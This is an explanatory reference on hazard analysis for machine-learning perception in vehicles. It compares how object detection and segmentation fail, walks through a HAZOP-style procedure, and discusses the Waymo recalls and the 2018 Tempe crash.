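# Hazard analysis for machine-learning perception, and what must be argued again when the perception task changes

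## Perception tasks, hazards and safety cases: the terms needed

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers look for the ways a system could cause harm, trace each one to its causes and set requirements to prevent it. Machine-learning perception is the use of trained models to turn sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the surroundings that other software can act on. A car may use this description to brake for a pedestrian, and a drone may use it to choose a landing site. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) explain in *The missing link* that developers prefer machine learning for perception tasks because the tasks are difficult to specify. It is easier to train a model on labelled examples than to write rules for what a pedestrian looks like. But without a full specification, developers have less to check the finished model against.

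### Four tasks, one street scene

Suppose, for example, that a car's camera captures a single image as the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at dusk. Two people are walking across side by side, and their outlines overlap in the image. A third stands at the kerb, half hidden by a parked van. The image is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high.

Image classification gives the whole image one label from a fixed list. These networks usually end in a layer that outputs a probability for each class, as the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) explains, and then select a single class. For the crossing, the label might be "pedestrian present", which doesn't show where the people are or how many there are.

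Object detection finds the objects of interest and assigns each to a class. *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the output as a set of bounding boxes, either two-dimensional in the image or three-dimensional in space. For a scene with three pedestrians and a van, a perfect detector would return three boxes labelled "pedestrian" and one labelled "van". A two-dimensional box is defined by four numbers, so the output for the three pedestrians would be twelve numbers and three labels.

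Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, pavement, van, pedestrian or sky, so this image gets 2,073,600 labels. The labels follow an object's shape far more closely than a box can, and they cover the road surface, for which a box would make little sense. But all pedestrian pixels carry the same label, so the two people walking together appear as one patch, and downstream software cannot tell from the labels alone whether the patch is one person or two.

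Instance segmentation removes that ambiguity by separating similar objects and giving each its own tag (*Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025), so the scene yields three pedestrian masks. Developers can also try to recover separate objects from semantic labels by grouping pixels afterwards. *AurigaNet* (2026), which presents a driving network with built-in instance segmentation of the drivable area, points out that earlier networks such as UNet and YOLOP need an extra clustering step to do this, and that a planner has to tell parallel paths apart. The clustering step can introduce errors, so any analysis of such a system has to include it.

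### The task and the component

So far "detection" has meant a job to do. Engineers also use the word loosely for the software that does the job, and a safety argument that mixes the two soon runs into trouble. Salay and colleagues keep them apart formally. They write a perception task as a function

T : X → Y

where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of possible outputs, and T gives the correct output for each input. A component C is also a function from X to Y, built to approximate T. In their example the task runs from camera images to sets of bounding boxes, and YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, supplies a component for it. A rival detector would be another component for the same task, with different strengths.

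A machine-learning component includes more than the trained network. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a road-sign detector whose first stage evens out light levels, removes sensor noise, resizes the image and may reject it. The software then draws boxes and classifies their contents. Changing the resizing step can alter the boxes, just as retraining can.

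Developers work from a collection of images, the labels people have drawn on them, and the rules those people followed, because nobody has T itself. Hawkins includes a rule that the box must contain the entire sign, even where something obscures part of it. By the same rule, the box for the half-hidden pedestrian should include the part of the body behind the van. A team that boxes only the visible part has specified a different right answer, so a detector that is correct under one rule will be wrong under the other.

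The distinction between task and component matters most when the perception system changes. If a team retrains its detector or buys a better one, C changes but T does not. If the team instead installs a semantic segmentation network, the outputs change from sets of boxes to grids of labels, so Y changes and T must change with it. Salay and colleagues find that the structure of their safety argument, meaning the choice of claims in it, depends on the task and not on the component. Engineers who replace a component but keep the task can therefore keep that structure, though they must measure error rates again. If the claims depend on the task, however, a new task may require different claims.

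### Misperceptions, hazards and triggering conditions

Salay and colleagues call an input together with its output a frame. A frame (x, y) is a misperception when y ≠ T(x). Taken literally, this means a box one pixel too wide is a misperception, and a real detector will produce one in nearly every image.

Most misperceptions do no harm. A missed vehicle may be dangerous if it is close to the car but harmless if it is far away. Time matters as well as distance. In one of Salay and colleagues' examples, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the danger comes from a sequence of errors over several frames that leads the driving software to treat the road as clear. A hazardous misperception is therefore a misperception, or a sequence of them, that can make the whole system behave dangerously in a given situation, so an error can be judged hazardous or not only when the situation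 is specified.

The car industry's usual reference for the remaining terms is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. Hazardous behaviour is something the car does, such as driving on towards an occupied crossing, or braking hard on a clear road with another vehicle close behind. A missing box is therefore never a hazard in this sense.

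ISO links these terms in a model of cause and effect. Applied to the crossing, it runs as follows.

| Step | At the crossing |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Dusk, and a pedestrian in dark clothes half hidden by a van |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector performs poorly on partly hidden people in low light |
| Misperception (ISO's broader term is "output insufficiency") | No box for that pedestrian in a run of frames |
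| Hazardous behaviour | The car keeps its speed |
| Hazard | A car too close to the crossing, and too fast, to stop in time |
| Harm | The pedestrian steps out and the car hits them |

A triggering condition is a circumstance in the scene that activates a weakness of the system. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the weakness is the system's poor accuracy. Both must be present for the system to fail. A detector that works poorly in low light may go months without incident if the car is driven only at midday, and dusk is likewise harmless if the detector works well in low light.

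Whether a hazard leads to harm also depends on conditions outside the system. Someone has to be in the way, and whoever could still prevent the collision has to fail to do so. An attentive driver might brake in time, so the same misperception can carry a different risk in a car with a supervising driver than in one without.

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which the driving system is designed to function. ISO allows these to be conditions of place, time and environment, or of the system itself, such as its speed. The ODD determines what the analysis must cover. If it includes dusk, the developer has to consider half-hidden people at dusk. An ODD limited to daylight still requires the developer to consider a driver who switches the system on at dusk, because ISO treats such foreseeable misuse as itself a possible triggering condition.

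### Why a system without faults can still be dangerous

Suppose an investigator examines the car after the collision in the table and finds that the camera was working, the memory held the right weights, the processor carried out every multiplication correctly, and the software matched its design. The network correctly computed the function it had learned in training, and its output for that image contained no box.

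ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers malfunctioning behaviour caused by random hardware failures or by systematic faults such as programming errors. ISO says the series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and addresses departures from it. That assumption works when designers can state what a function should do and build exactly that. It fits perception badly, because a perception function can run exactly as intended and still describe the street incorrectly, and the standard does not cover such errors.

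ISO 21448 fills the gap by covering unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which it divides into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers specified. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's limited range. ISO notes that the causes it lists are particularly relevant to machine learning. These include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to varied conditions.

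The division between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because the remedies differ. In the crossing example, error-correcting memory might have prevented the collision if a corrupted memory cell had altered the network's weights. It would not help a detector that is weak at dusk, so the developer would have to improve the detector, add another sensor, or restrict when and how fast the car may drive. A full analysis needs both standards, because the missing box and the collision look the same in both cases.

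ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI in vehicles. Its additions include a model of how AI errors arise, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on data and on the safety argument. The hazard analysis itself remains part of the vehicle-level work under the other two standards.

### What a safety case is

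A safety case is the argument that connects the documents from analysis and testing to the claim that a system is safe. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the general form, the assurance case, as a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. Because the argument applies only to the defined environment, a safety case for a car in one city does not cover the same car in another.

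The argument starts from an overall claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is small enough for evidence to support it directly. Hawkins's requirements for detecting stop signs can serve as a miniature:

- Claim: within its ODD, the component meets the safety requirements for stop signs.
- Assumption: the analysis of the whole vehicle arrived at the right requirements.
- Strategy: argue separately about signs the component misses, signs it reports where there are none, and signs it puts in the wrong place.
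- Supporting claims: it detects the sign correctly in 95% of frames in which one stands within 80 metres; where there is no sign, the probability that it reports none is above 99% per frame; it places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
- Evidence: results on test images assembled by people who took no part in developing the model.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a standard way of drawing such an argument. Claims, called goals, go in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms, and references to evidence, called solutions, in circles. Assumptions go in ovals marked with an A. Arrows show which element supports which, so a reviewer can point to any step they doubt.

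SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish the truth of what it documents, so a well-drawn diagram can still contain a bad argument. One step in Hawkins's example deserves scrutiny for this reason. For testing, the example replaces the three supporting claims with one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are real and how well its boxes fit. Hawkins says that developers must justify the choice of threshold against all three requirements. This matters because a detector that finds 92% of the signs within 80 metres, boxes them well and never reports a sign that is not there would score about 0.92 and pass, despite falling short of the 95% requirement.

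### A finished case and a new model

The wording of a safety case becomes more specific to one kind of output as the argument moves from the vehicle to the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give a pedestrian example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. At the vehicle level, the perception component must identify people on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. They write that requirements at this stage are independent of any machine-learning technology or metric. At the model level, the requirement is that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

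Suppose a team has completed a safety case on this basis, with the hazard analysis, the box requirement, thousands of labelled images and a set of test results that an assessor has accepted. The team then wants to change the model. It may have a better detector, or it may want a segmentation network because the planner needs the outline of the free road. It may also want a single network that performs several tasks, such as *AurigaNet*, which combines object detection, lane detection and segmentation of the drivable area.

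The team can run the old tests on a new detector because the 10% rule still applies to its boxes. A semantic segmentation network produces no boxes, so the team can't apply the rule to it, and earlier results under the rule are not evidence about it. The car must still perceive people on the crossing from 50 metres away. The team has to find where the old argument stops holding between that requirement and the 10% rule before it can say how much of the safety case it must argue again.

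## How detection and segmentation fail differently

The 10% rule from the pedestrian safety case limits only one error, a box drawn too large. It does not cover a detector missing a pedestrian, reporting one who is not there, or deleting one of two people who stand close together. A segmentation network makes other errors, such as fusing two people into one mask. A hazard analysis therefore needs to list the ways each kind of output can be wrong and, for each one, what the planner (the software that chooses the car's path and speed) will treat as true.

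The table gives such a list for boxes and masks. "False belief" means incorrect information about the street, which the planner would act on. The triggering conditions are typical examples, and their effects vary by component.

| Failure mode | Task | False belief | Typical triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Detection | No one is there | A small, distant or partly hidden person |
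| Ghost object | Detection | Someone is standing on empty road | A poster, statue or reflection |
| Misplaced or mis-sized box | Detection | The object is nearer, further away or in another lane | An object partly hidden or cut off by the image edge |
| Wrong class | Detection | The object will move like something else | An unusual viewpoint, or a skip that looks like a lorry |
| Duplicate box | Detection | There are two objects instead of one | A long, thin object |
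| Neighbour deleted | Detection with pruning of overlapping boxes | There is one person instead of two | People almost in line with the camera |
| Missed region | Semantic or instance segmentation | The road continues where the object stands | A small or thin object |
| Wrong class over a region | Semantic or instance segmentation | Pavement is road, or a pole is a person | Surfaces or shapes that look alike |
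| Boundary error | Semantic or instance segmentation | The object or the free road ends too early or too late | Blur, uneven light, similar colours |
| Incomplete mask | Instance segmentation | The object is smaller than it is | An open door or an unusual load |
| One object split in two | Instance segmentation, or semantic labels with grouping | There are two objects with a gap between them | A lamp post in front of a long vehicle |
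| Two objects merged | Instance segmentation, or semantic labels with grouping | There is one wide object | People whose outlines touch |

### Sorting a detector's errors

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sorted detection errors into six types according to how far each predicted box overlaps a true one. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. With the default thresholds, the types are:

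- Classification error: the box overlaps an object by at least 0.5 but has the wrong class.
- Localisation error: the class is right, but the overlap is only between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Combined error: the class is wrong and the overlap is between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Duplicate: the box fits an object that already has a higher-scoring box.
- Background error: the box overlaps nothing by more than 0.1. This is the ghost object.
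- Missed object: the object has no box, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it.

These thresholds come from computer-vision benchmarks and have no particular connection with safety. Two boxes of the same size and width w, offset sideways by a distance d, have an IoU of (w − d)/(w + d), which falls to 0.5 when d is a third of w. A lorry 2.5 metres wide could therefore appear 80 centimetres from its true position, perhaps in the next lane, and still count as found. But if a detector boxes only the visible 40% of a partly hidden pedestrian, and the labelling rule requires a box around the whole body, the result counts as a localisation error even though the planner receives a box for a real person.

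Bolya and colleagues measured the effect of each error type by correcting it alone and recording how much the model's overall score rose. They tested Mask R-CNN, a network that outputs both boxes and masks, on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs. For its boxes, correcting missed objects raised the score by 7.0 points, localisation errors by 6.2, background errors by 4.1 and duplicates by 0.2. When they increased the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain from correcting localisation errors grew to 55.1 points. The boxes were the same both times, so a claim that a detector "rarely misplaces objects" means little unless it states the overlap threshold.

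Bad labels caused 50 of the 100 most confident background errors and 30 of the 100 most confident localisation errors. An engineer should look at the images before treating a ghost object as a fault in the detector.

The six types describe the output but not its cause. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced each miss by two older detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, to a stage of the processing. On COCO, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. Most often, the network placed a good box around the object but then classified its contents as background. This explained about 58% of the misses in Faster R-CNN and 78% in RetinaNet, while the stage that adjusts the box's position caused at most 2.5%.

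The causes changed with the conditions. When a person turned household objects to odd angles in front of a robot, confusion between classes became the main cause. In images from robots underground, 83% to 95% of the misses were objects classified as background. Low-light photographs from the internet gave much the same pattern as COCO. Miller and colleagues conclude that benchmark results do not reliably predict why a detector will fail on a robot, and the same caution applies to a car.

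Training can also make small objects hard to find. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the maker's account of a recent detector family, explains that a common training method matches objects to points on a grid. An object smaller than the grid spacing may contain no point, and then the network learns nothing from it. YOLO26 changes the matching so that the network always learns from the smallest objects.

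In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give many examples of ghost objects and wrong classes. They ran four detectors and one segmentation network on more than 12,000 images, including 3,769 road scenes. Three researchers then defined 21 groups of detection errors and 21 of segmentation errors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these groups. The largest detection group contains 2,449 cases of a red traffic sign detected as a stop sign. Other groups include 1,558 missed cars that were partly hidden, 604 skips detected as lorries and 249 missed people inside cars. The counts pool errors from several models, so they are not error rates for any one model, but the groups give an analyst specific conditions to look for.

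A plausible condition may not matter. Zhang and colleagues' software proposes conditions and then checks whether errors become more common as a condition applies more strongly. Errors showed no consistent trend for "very distant cars", and there were too few cars heavily hidden by trees to tell whether that condition mattered. Bicycles partly hidden by a person were a weak spot. Retraining a detector with extra weight on such images raised its bicycle score from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining.

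### How pruning can delete a person

Many detectors propose several boxes for each object and remove the extra ones by non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) describes how NMS keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a threshold. NMS then repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains, until it has kept or deleted every box.

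NMS treats boxes that overlap heavily as duplicates, which is wrong when one person stands partly behind another. Suppose the two people on the crossing have boxes 60 pixels wide and equally tall, one 15 pixels to the right of the other. The IoU is 45/75, or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, NMS deletes the lower-scoring box although both are correct. Raising the threshold to 0.7 keeps both boxes, but also keeps more duplicates elsewhere in the image.

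In *NMS by Representative Region*, Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020) measured this loss separately from a detector's other errors. They imagined a perfect detector that draws an exact box around each of 99,481 people in CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes. NMS with a threshold of 0.5 left 90,232 boxes, so more than 9% of the people lost their box. At 0.7 the loss was about 1%.

Real detectors miss more people in crowds, and pruning is only part of the reason. *ODAM* (2023) splits the people in CrowdHuman into two groups: those whose true boxes overlap another person's by more than 0.5, and everyone else. Faster R-CNN found 64.2% of the first group and 83.6% of the second. A modified pruning step raised the share found in the first group by 4 points for Faster R-CNN and by 13.5 points, from 61.6% to 75.1%, for another detector, FCOS. A team therefore has to test its own detector to learn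 how much a better pruning step would help.

The labelling rule also affects the result. A rule that boxes must include hidden parts, like the one Hawkins gives for road signs, makes the boxes of neighbouring pedestrians overlap more. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, two people's full-body boxes have an IoU of 0.63, while the boxes around their visible parts have an IoU of 0.18. Huang and colleagues' method predicts both boxes for each person and removes duplicate detections by comparing the visible-part boxes. In their network, this raised the share of people found from 88.6% to 93.3%.

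Some detectors work without NMS. *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020) reports that NMS kept only 95% of the true boxes in CrowdHuman, whereas RetinaNet and FCOS, retrained to output one box per object, found 98.1% and 97.6% of the people. Most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS, according to Jocher and colleagues, but YOLO26 can run without it. Detectors designed to work without NMS can still output duplicate boxes. When *Order Matters* (2026) added NMS to such detectors, a threshold of 0.7 removed correct boxes in crowded scenes and lowered accuracy slightly. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 raised accuracy slightly but left more duplicates.

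When a team replaces a detector that uses non-maximum suppression (NMS) with YOLO26, the likely failures change even though the task stays the same. By default, YOLO26 has no pruning step that could delete the box of a person close to another, but the team has to test whether the network itself outputs one box for two people. YOLO26 also has an optional second output branch for applications that put accuracy first. That branch produces overlapping boxes that need pruning, so a configuration change could bring the old failure back.

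### What a correct box leaves out

Even when a detector draws every box correctly, an upright rectangle describes some shapes badly. A barrier arm 4 metres long and 10 centimetres thick, stopped at 45 degrees, needs a box about 2.9 metres square, and the arm fills only 5% of it. The planner receives the whole box as an obstacle, with no indication of which part is solid.

A level chain across a driveway fits its box well, but because the chain is thin, a small error in the box's position greatly reduces the IoU. If the chain is 4 pixels thick in the image, a box of the right size placed 2 pixels too high has an IoU of one third and counts as a localisation error. The same shift for a pedestrian 160 pixels tall leaves the IoU at about 0.98. NMS can also fail to remove duplicate detections of the chain. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps two boxes that are 2 pixels apart because they overlap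 too little, so the planner may receive two chains.

Whoever writes the labelling rule has to decide whether a vehicle's box includes overhanging objects. Suppose a lorry carries a ladder that sticks out two metres behind it at head height. A three-dimensional box around only the lorry's body makes the space the ladder occupies appear free, while a box that includes the ladder makes the empty road underneath appear solid. Neither box is a misperception if it follows the rule. The fault is in the task definition, so better training would not remove it. In ISO's terms, it is an insufficiency of specification.

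Rotated boxes fit diagonal objects more closely than upright ones. Jocher and colleagues note that developers adopted them for aerial images, where upright boxes overlap too much. The YOLO26 family offers upright boxes, rotated boxes and instance masks, so a team can change its perception task without changing its supplier or the name of its model.

### What a segmentation network gets wrong

A detector that overlooks an object outputs nothing at that spot. A semantic segmentation network has to give every pixel a class, so it assigns the pixels of an overlooked object to another class. If it labels the pixels of a chain "road", the planner receives a positive report that the way is clear. The network's list of classes may not even include the right one. Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled street scenes, has 19 classes that include fences and poles but not chains.

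Nekrasov, Shen and Reid (2018), in *Diagnostics in Semantic Segmentation*, sorted wrong pixels by the label they received. In a mislocalisation, the label is correct for something close by, as when the edge of a pedestrian's mask extends onto the road. In the remaining errors, the network confuses the correct class with a similar class, a dissimilar class, or the background if the label set has one. Both networks in the study did worst on small objects and extreme shapes. On Cityscapes, one of them, ResNet-38, reached an IoU of 98% for road and 83% for people, but 62% for poles and 61% for fences.

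Networks have improved since 2018, but the same boundary error still lowers IoU more for thin objects than for wide ones. If a mask is one pixel too wide on each side, a pole 4 pixels wide gets an IoU of 0.67 and a bus 400 pixels wide gets 0.995. Nekrasov and colleagues found a different problem with small objects. When they enlarged part of the image fourfold and ran the network again, the share of correct pixels on small cars rose from 42% to 81%. They had only eight images with such cars, but the result suggests that the images contained detail the network could not use at the original scale.

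When a segmentation network gives a whole region the wrong class, it can miss a person or label something else as one. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, give the examples of a person labelled as a fire hydrant and a traffic pole labelled as a person. Their tool looks for the second kind of error by cutting out each region labelled "person" and using another model to check whether a person is in it. This works without hand-drawn labels, which are scarce for real driving footage. However, the tool can't reveal missed pedestrians, because it examines only regions that the network has labelled as people. A team working on pedestrian braking would need a different test to find them.

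Instance segmentation has the same kinds of error as detection, plus errors in the shape and number of objects. Zhang and colleagues instructed a language model to suggest possible failures. For detection, their instructions listed false positives, false negatives and wrong classes. For instance segmentation, they added boundary errors, incomplete masks, splits and merges. The errors they collected include several of these, such as ties with unclear edges against clothing of a similar colour, and piles of oranges merged into one. Most of the groups of segmentation errors involve household objects and food, so they are evidence that these failures occur, but not of how often they occur in traffic.

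Zhang and colleagues appear to use "over-segmentation" in two senses. In their instructions, it means splitting one object into several, but one of their error groups is a bed "over-segmented together with person", which appears to mean a mask that spreads from the bed onto the person. Anyone recording such failures for a hazard analysis should describe the output in plain words.

Because Mask R-CNN produces both boxes and masks, Bolya and colleagues could compare the two directly. On COCO, localisation errors lowered the score by 9.3 points for masks and 6.2 for boxes. On LVIS, a dataset whose masks were checked more carefully, the network localised masks better than boxes. Part of the difference on COCO may therefore come from poor labels.

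Instance masks can also inherit a detector's mistakes. Jocher and colleagues describe how Ultralytics' networks build each mask from a shared set of patterns, mixed in proportions that come from the detection. An object that isn't detected gets no mask. YOLACT, an earlier network of this kind, also crops the finished mask to the detected box, so a box that is too small can cut off an outstretched arm. A team that moves from boxes to such masks can't assume that detection failures no longer matter.

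### Why semantic segmentation cannot count

Even a network that made no errors would show the two people at the crossing as a single patch, because the task itself (T in Salay and colleagues' notation) can give the same output for one person and for two. The network's output therefore can't supply the number of people.

Counting connected patches after segmentation can also give too high a total, because one person behind a lamp post forms two patches. If two other people in the same image touch and form a single patch, the errors can cancel and leave the total correct by accident. Whether such merges and splits matter depends on how the planner uses the result. Pedestrian pixels on a crossing may be enough for the planner to stop before it, but predicting where each person will walk requires the number of people and which pixels belong to each.

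### Occupancy and distance

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and marks each one as occupied or free, often with a class. Developers increasingly use it alongside boxes or in place of them. It can show an overhanging ladder with free space underneath, and it can mark an obstacle that fits none of the system's classes. Its typical errors are holes in real objects, occupied cells on empty road, and wrong predictions about space the sensors can't see, such as behind the parked van. Cell size also limits how accurately it can represent thin objects. A chain 2 centimetres thick takes up a quarter of one per cent of the volume of a cell 40 centimetres on each side. If the labelling rule counts that cell as occupied, the planner receives a barrier 40 centimetres thick; otherwise, the chain is missing from the planner's input. Plain occupancy cells, like semantic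 labels, also don't show where one object ends and the next begins.

Distance estimation assigns a distance to each object or each pixel. A single image does not fix distance, so a system with one camera has to infer it from clues such as apparent size. The simplest method uses Z = fH/h, where Z is the distance, f the camera's focal length in pixels, H the person's assumed height and h the height of the box in pixels. With f = 1,500 and H = 1.7 metres, a box 51 pixels high gives a distance of 50 metres. A box 10% too short raises the estimate to almost 56 metres. A wrong assumption about height can cause a larger error. A child 1.2 metres tall at 50 metres would appear to be 71 metres away, even with a perfect box and the correct class. Networks that estimate distance for every pixel may also blur a person's distance into the background at the outline, or give a shop window the distance of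 the scene reflected in it.

### Collisions with gates and chains

Waymo's driverless taxis have collided with barriers that boxes and masks describe badly. In May 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after reports of 22 incidents, some of them collisions with gates and chains. A year later Waymo filed a recall covering software in 1,212 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had already updated the whole fleet before filing the recall.

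Waymo attributes these collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the driving system responded, and it marks the entry for the cause "not reported". The official record therefore leaves open whether perception or planning was at fault in any given collision. Waymo also does not name a type of output, so the record does not support attributing the collisions to a failure of bounding boxes.

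The report for an earlier recall is more specific. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision. The pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge around it, it was in the car's intended path, the car had nothing else nearby to avoid, and the perception system had given the pole a "low damage score". NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 and cited both recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

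Perception had registered the pole as an object but gave it the wrong damage score. This error was neither a missed box nor a missed region, and a list of failure modes that covers only shape, position, class and number would omit it. If a component attaches other values to an object, such as a damage score or a predicted speed, the analysis needs an entry for each of them.

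## Carrying out a hazard analysis for one perception task

A list of failure modes describes how boxes and masks can be wrong, but not which errors can hurt someone. To identify those, an analyst has to trace each error from the component, through the software that uses its output, to what the car does on a particular street.

This work can be organised as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method engineers developed for chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team combines each quantity in a design with short guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", and considers whether the resulting deviation could happen and what would follow. For a valve, combining "more" with "flow" gives too much flow. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that there are no standard guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. In *Safety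 Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) revised the guide words for perception, and much of the procedure below follows their method.

The perception analysis starts from hazards that engineers have already found by analysing the whole vehicle, such as driving on towards an occupied crossing. It looks for perception errors that could cause those hazards. It is most useful once the team has chosen its sensors and the kind of model, because there is no definite output to analyse before then.

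### The procedure

1. Fix the output and its consumers. The team writes down exactly what leaves the component and which software reads it. A box may go to a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame and estimates speed, and also to a screen for the passengers. A missing box can be dangerous in the tracker and trivial on the screen.

2. List the deviations. Molloy and McDermid use ten guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, other than, reverse, early, late and intermittent. "No" covers a missed pedestrian, "as well as" a ghost object and "other than" a wrong class. "Reverse" covers a pedestrian who seems to be walking away but is approaching. They added "intermittent" because real systems find an object, lose it and find it again.

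3. Trace each deviation to the car's behaviour. The analyst works out what the tracker does with the error, what the planner then believes, and whether the car brakes, steers or carries on. The planner usually has nothing to check its picture of the street against, so it has to treat that picture as true. Duration matters here, since a tracker may bridge one missing frame but not ten.

4. Name the situations in which that behaviour causes harm. In Molloy and McDermid's analysis of a lane-centring system, one deviation is that the system takes an area beside the road for part of the drivable area. On a motorway the car may drive onto the hard shoulder. In a town it may drive onto the pavement.

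5. Find the triggering conditions for each deviation. Some are deliberate. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) therefore propose a joint workflow that assesses hazards and security threats to driving networks together.

6. Rate the risk. Severity is how badly someone could be hurt, exposure is how often the situation arises, and controllability is how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. The team then writes a safety requirement for each row that needs one.

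The number of rows grows quickly. Molloy and McDermid's lane-centring example has six parameters and three types of road, so ten guide words would give 180 combinations. They keep the table manageable by modelling the system at a high level and skipping guide words that only repeat an earlier result. They kept five guide words for the drivable area and three for the car's position in its lane.

### A pedestrian half hidden by a van

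Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 40 km/h past parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from beside a van that hides half of their body. In one design, a detector sends bounding boxes to a tracker, and the planner brakes when it predicts that a tracked pedestrian will enter the lane. In a second design, which has no tracker, a semantic segmentation network labels each pixel. A mapping step then projects the labels onto the ground and groups the pedestrian pixels into patches, and the planner brakes when a patch reaches the lane or a margin beside it.

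The table is this reference's own illustration and does not come from a published analysis.

| Guide word | Box output | Pixel-label output | What the car does | Do the outputs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No box, so no track | The person's pixels carry the label "van" or "pavement" | Keeps its speed | Only in the form of the error |
| As well as | A box around a picture of a person on the van | A patch of "person" labels on the same picture | Brakes for nobody, and the car behind may hit it | No |
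| Late | The first box arrives after the person steps out | The patch is too small for the mapping step to accept until the person steps out | Brakes late | In the cause |
| Other than (class) | "Bicycle" in place of "pedestrian", so the tracker predicts the wrong path | "Pole" in place of "person", so the planner expects a fixed object | Brakes late or not at all | In the route to the behaviour |
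| Other than (place) | The whole box sits too far towards the pavement | "Road" labels spill over the edge of the person | Brakes late | Yes: one error moves the person, the other trims them |
| Part of | The box covers only the visible half, so its centre is about 10 cm off | No deviation, because hidden parts have no pixels to label | Brakes in time | Yes |
| Less | Two people stand together and pruning deletes one box | One patch covers both, which is also the correct output | With boxes, may set off while the second person is still crossing; with labels, waits until the patch clears the lane | Yes |
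| Intermittent | The tracker keeps losing the person and has no reliable speed for them | The patch appears and disappears | With boxes, brakes late; with labels, brakes and releases repeatedly | Yes |

In the "no" and "as well as" rows, both designs lead to the same behaviour on the same street, so the team can reuse the situation and the risk ratings and needs to rework only the description of the error. The last four rows need a fresh analysis. In the "less" row, the segmentation network has made no mistake, so a search for wrong labels would miss this row. The analyst has to record the missing head count as a limit of the task.

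The "part of" row assumes a labelling rule that requires a box around the whole body. The deviation is harmless here, but it would matter if the van hid the pedestrian's legs and the system estimated distance from the height of the box.

The two dangerous behaviours in the table need different ratings. ISO 26262 combines the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with "QM" (quality management) for cases that need no special safety measures. Suppose the team rates a failure to brake as S3 because the injury could be fatal, E3 because the situation is fairly common in towns, and C3 because the car has no driver and the pedestrian has little time to react. The standard's lookup table gives level C. With an attentive driver, the team might choose C2, which would lower the level to B. Needless braking might be S2, E3 and C2, which gives A. These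 levels apply to malfunctions, and ISO 21448 does not assign them to weaknesses of a working detector, but the ratings still help a team decide which rows to deal with first.

### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018 a test car running Uber's driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) includes the system's record of the last seconds. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but its classification of her kept changing.

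| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
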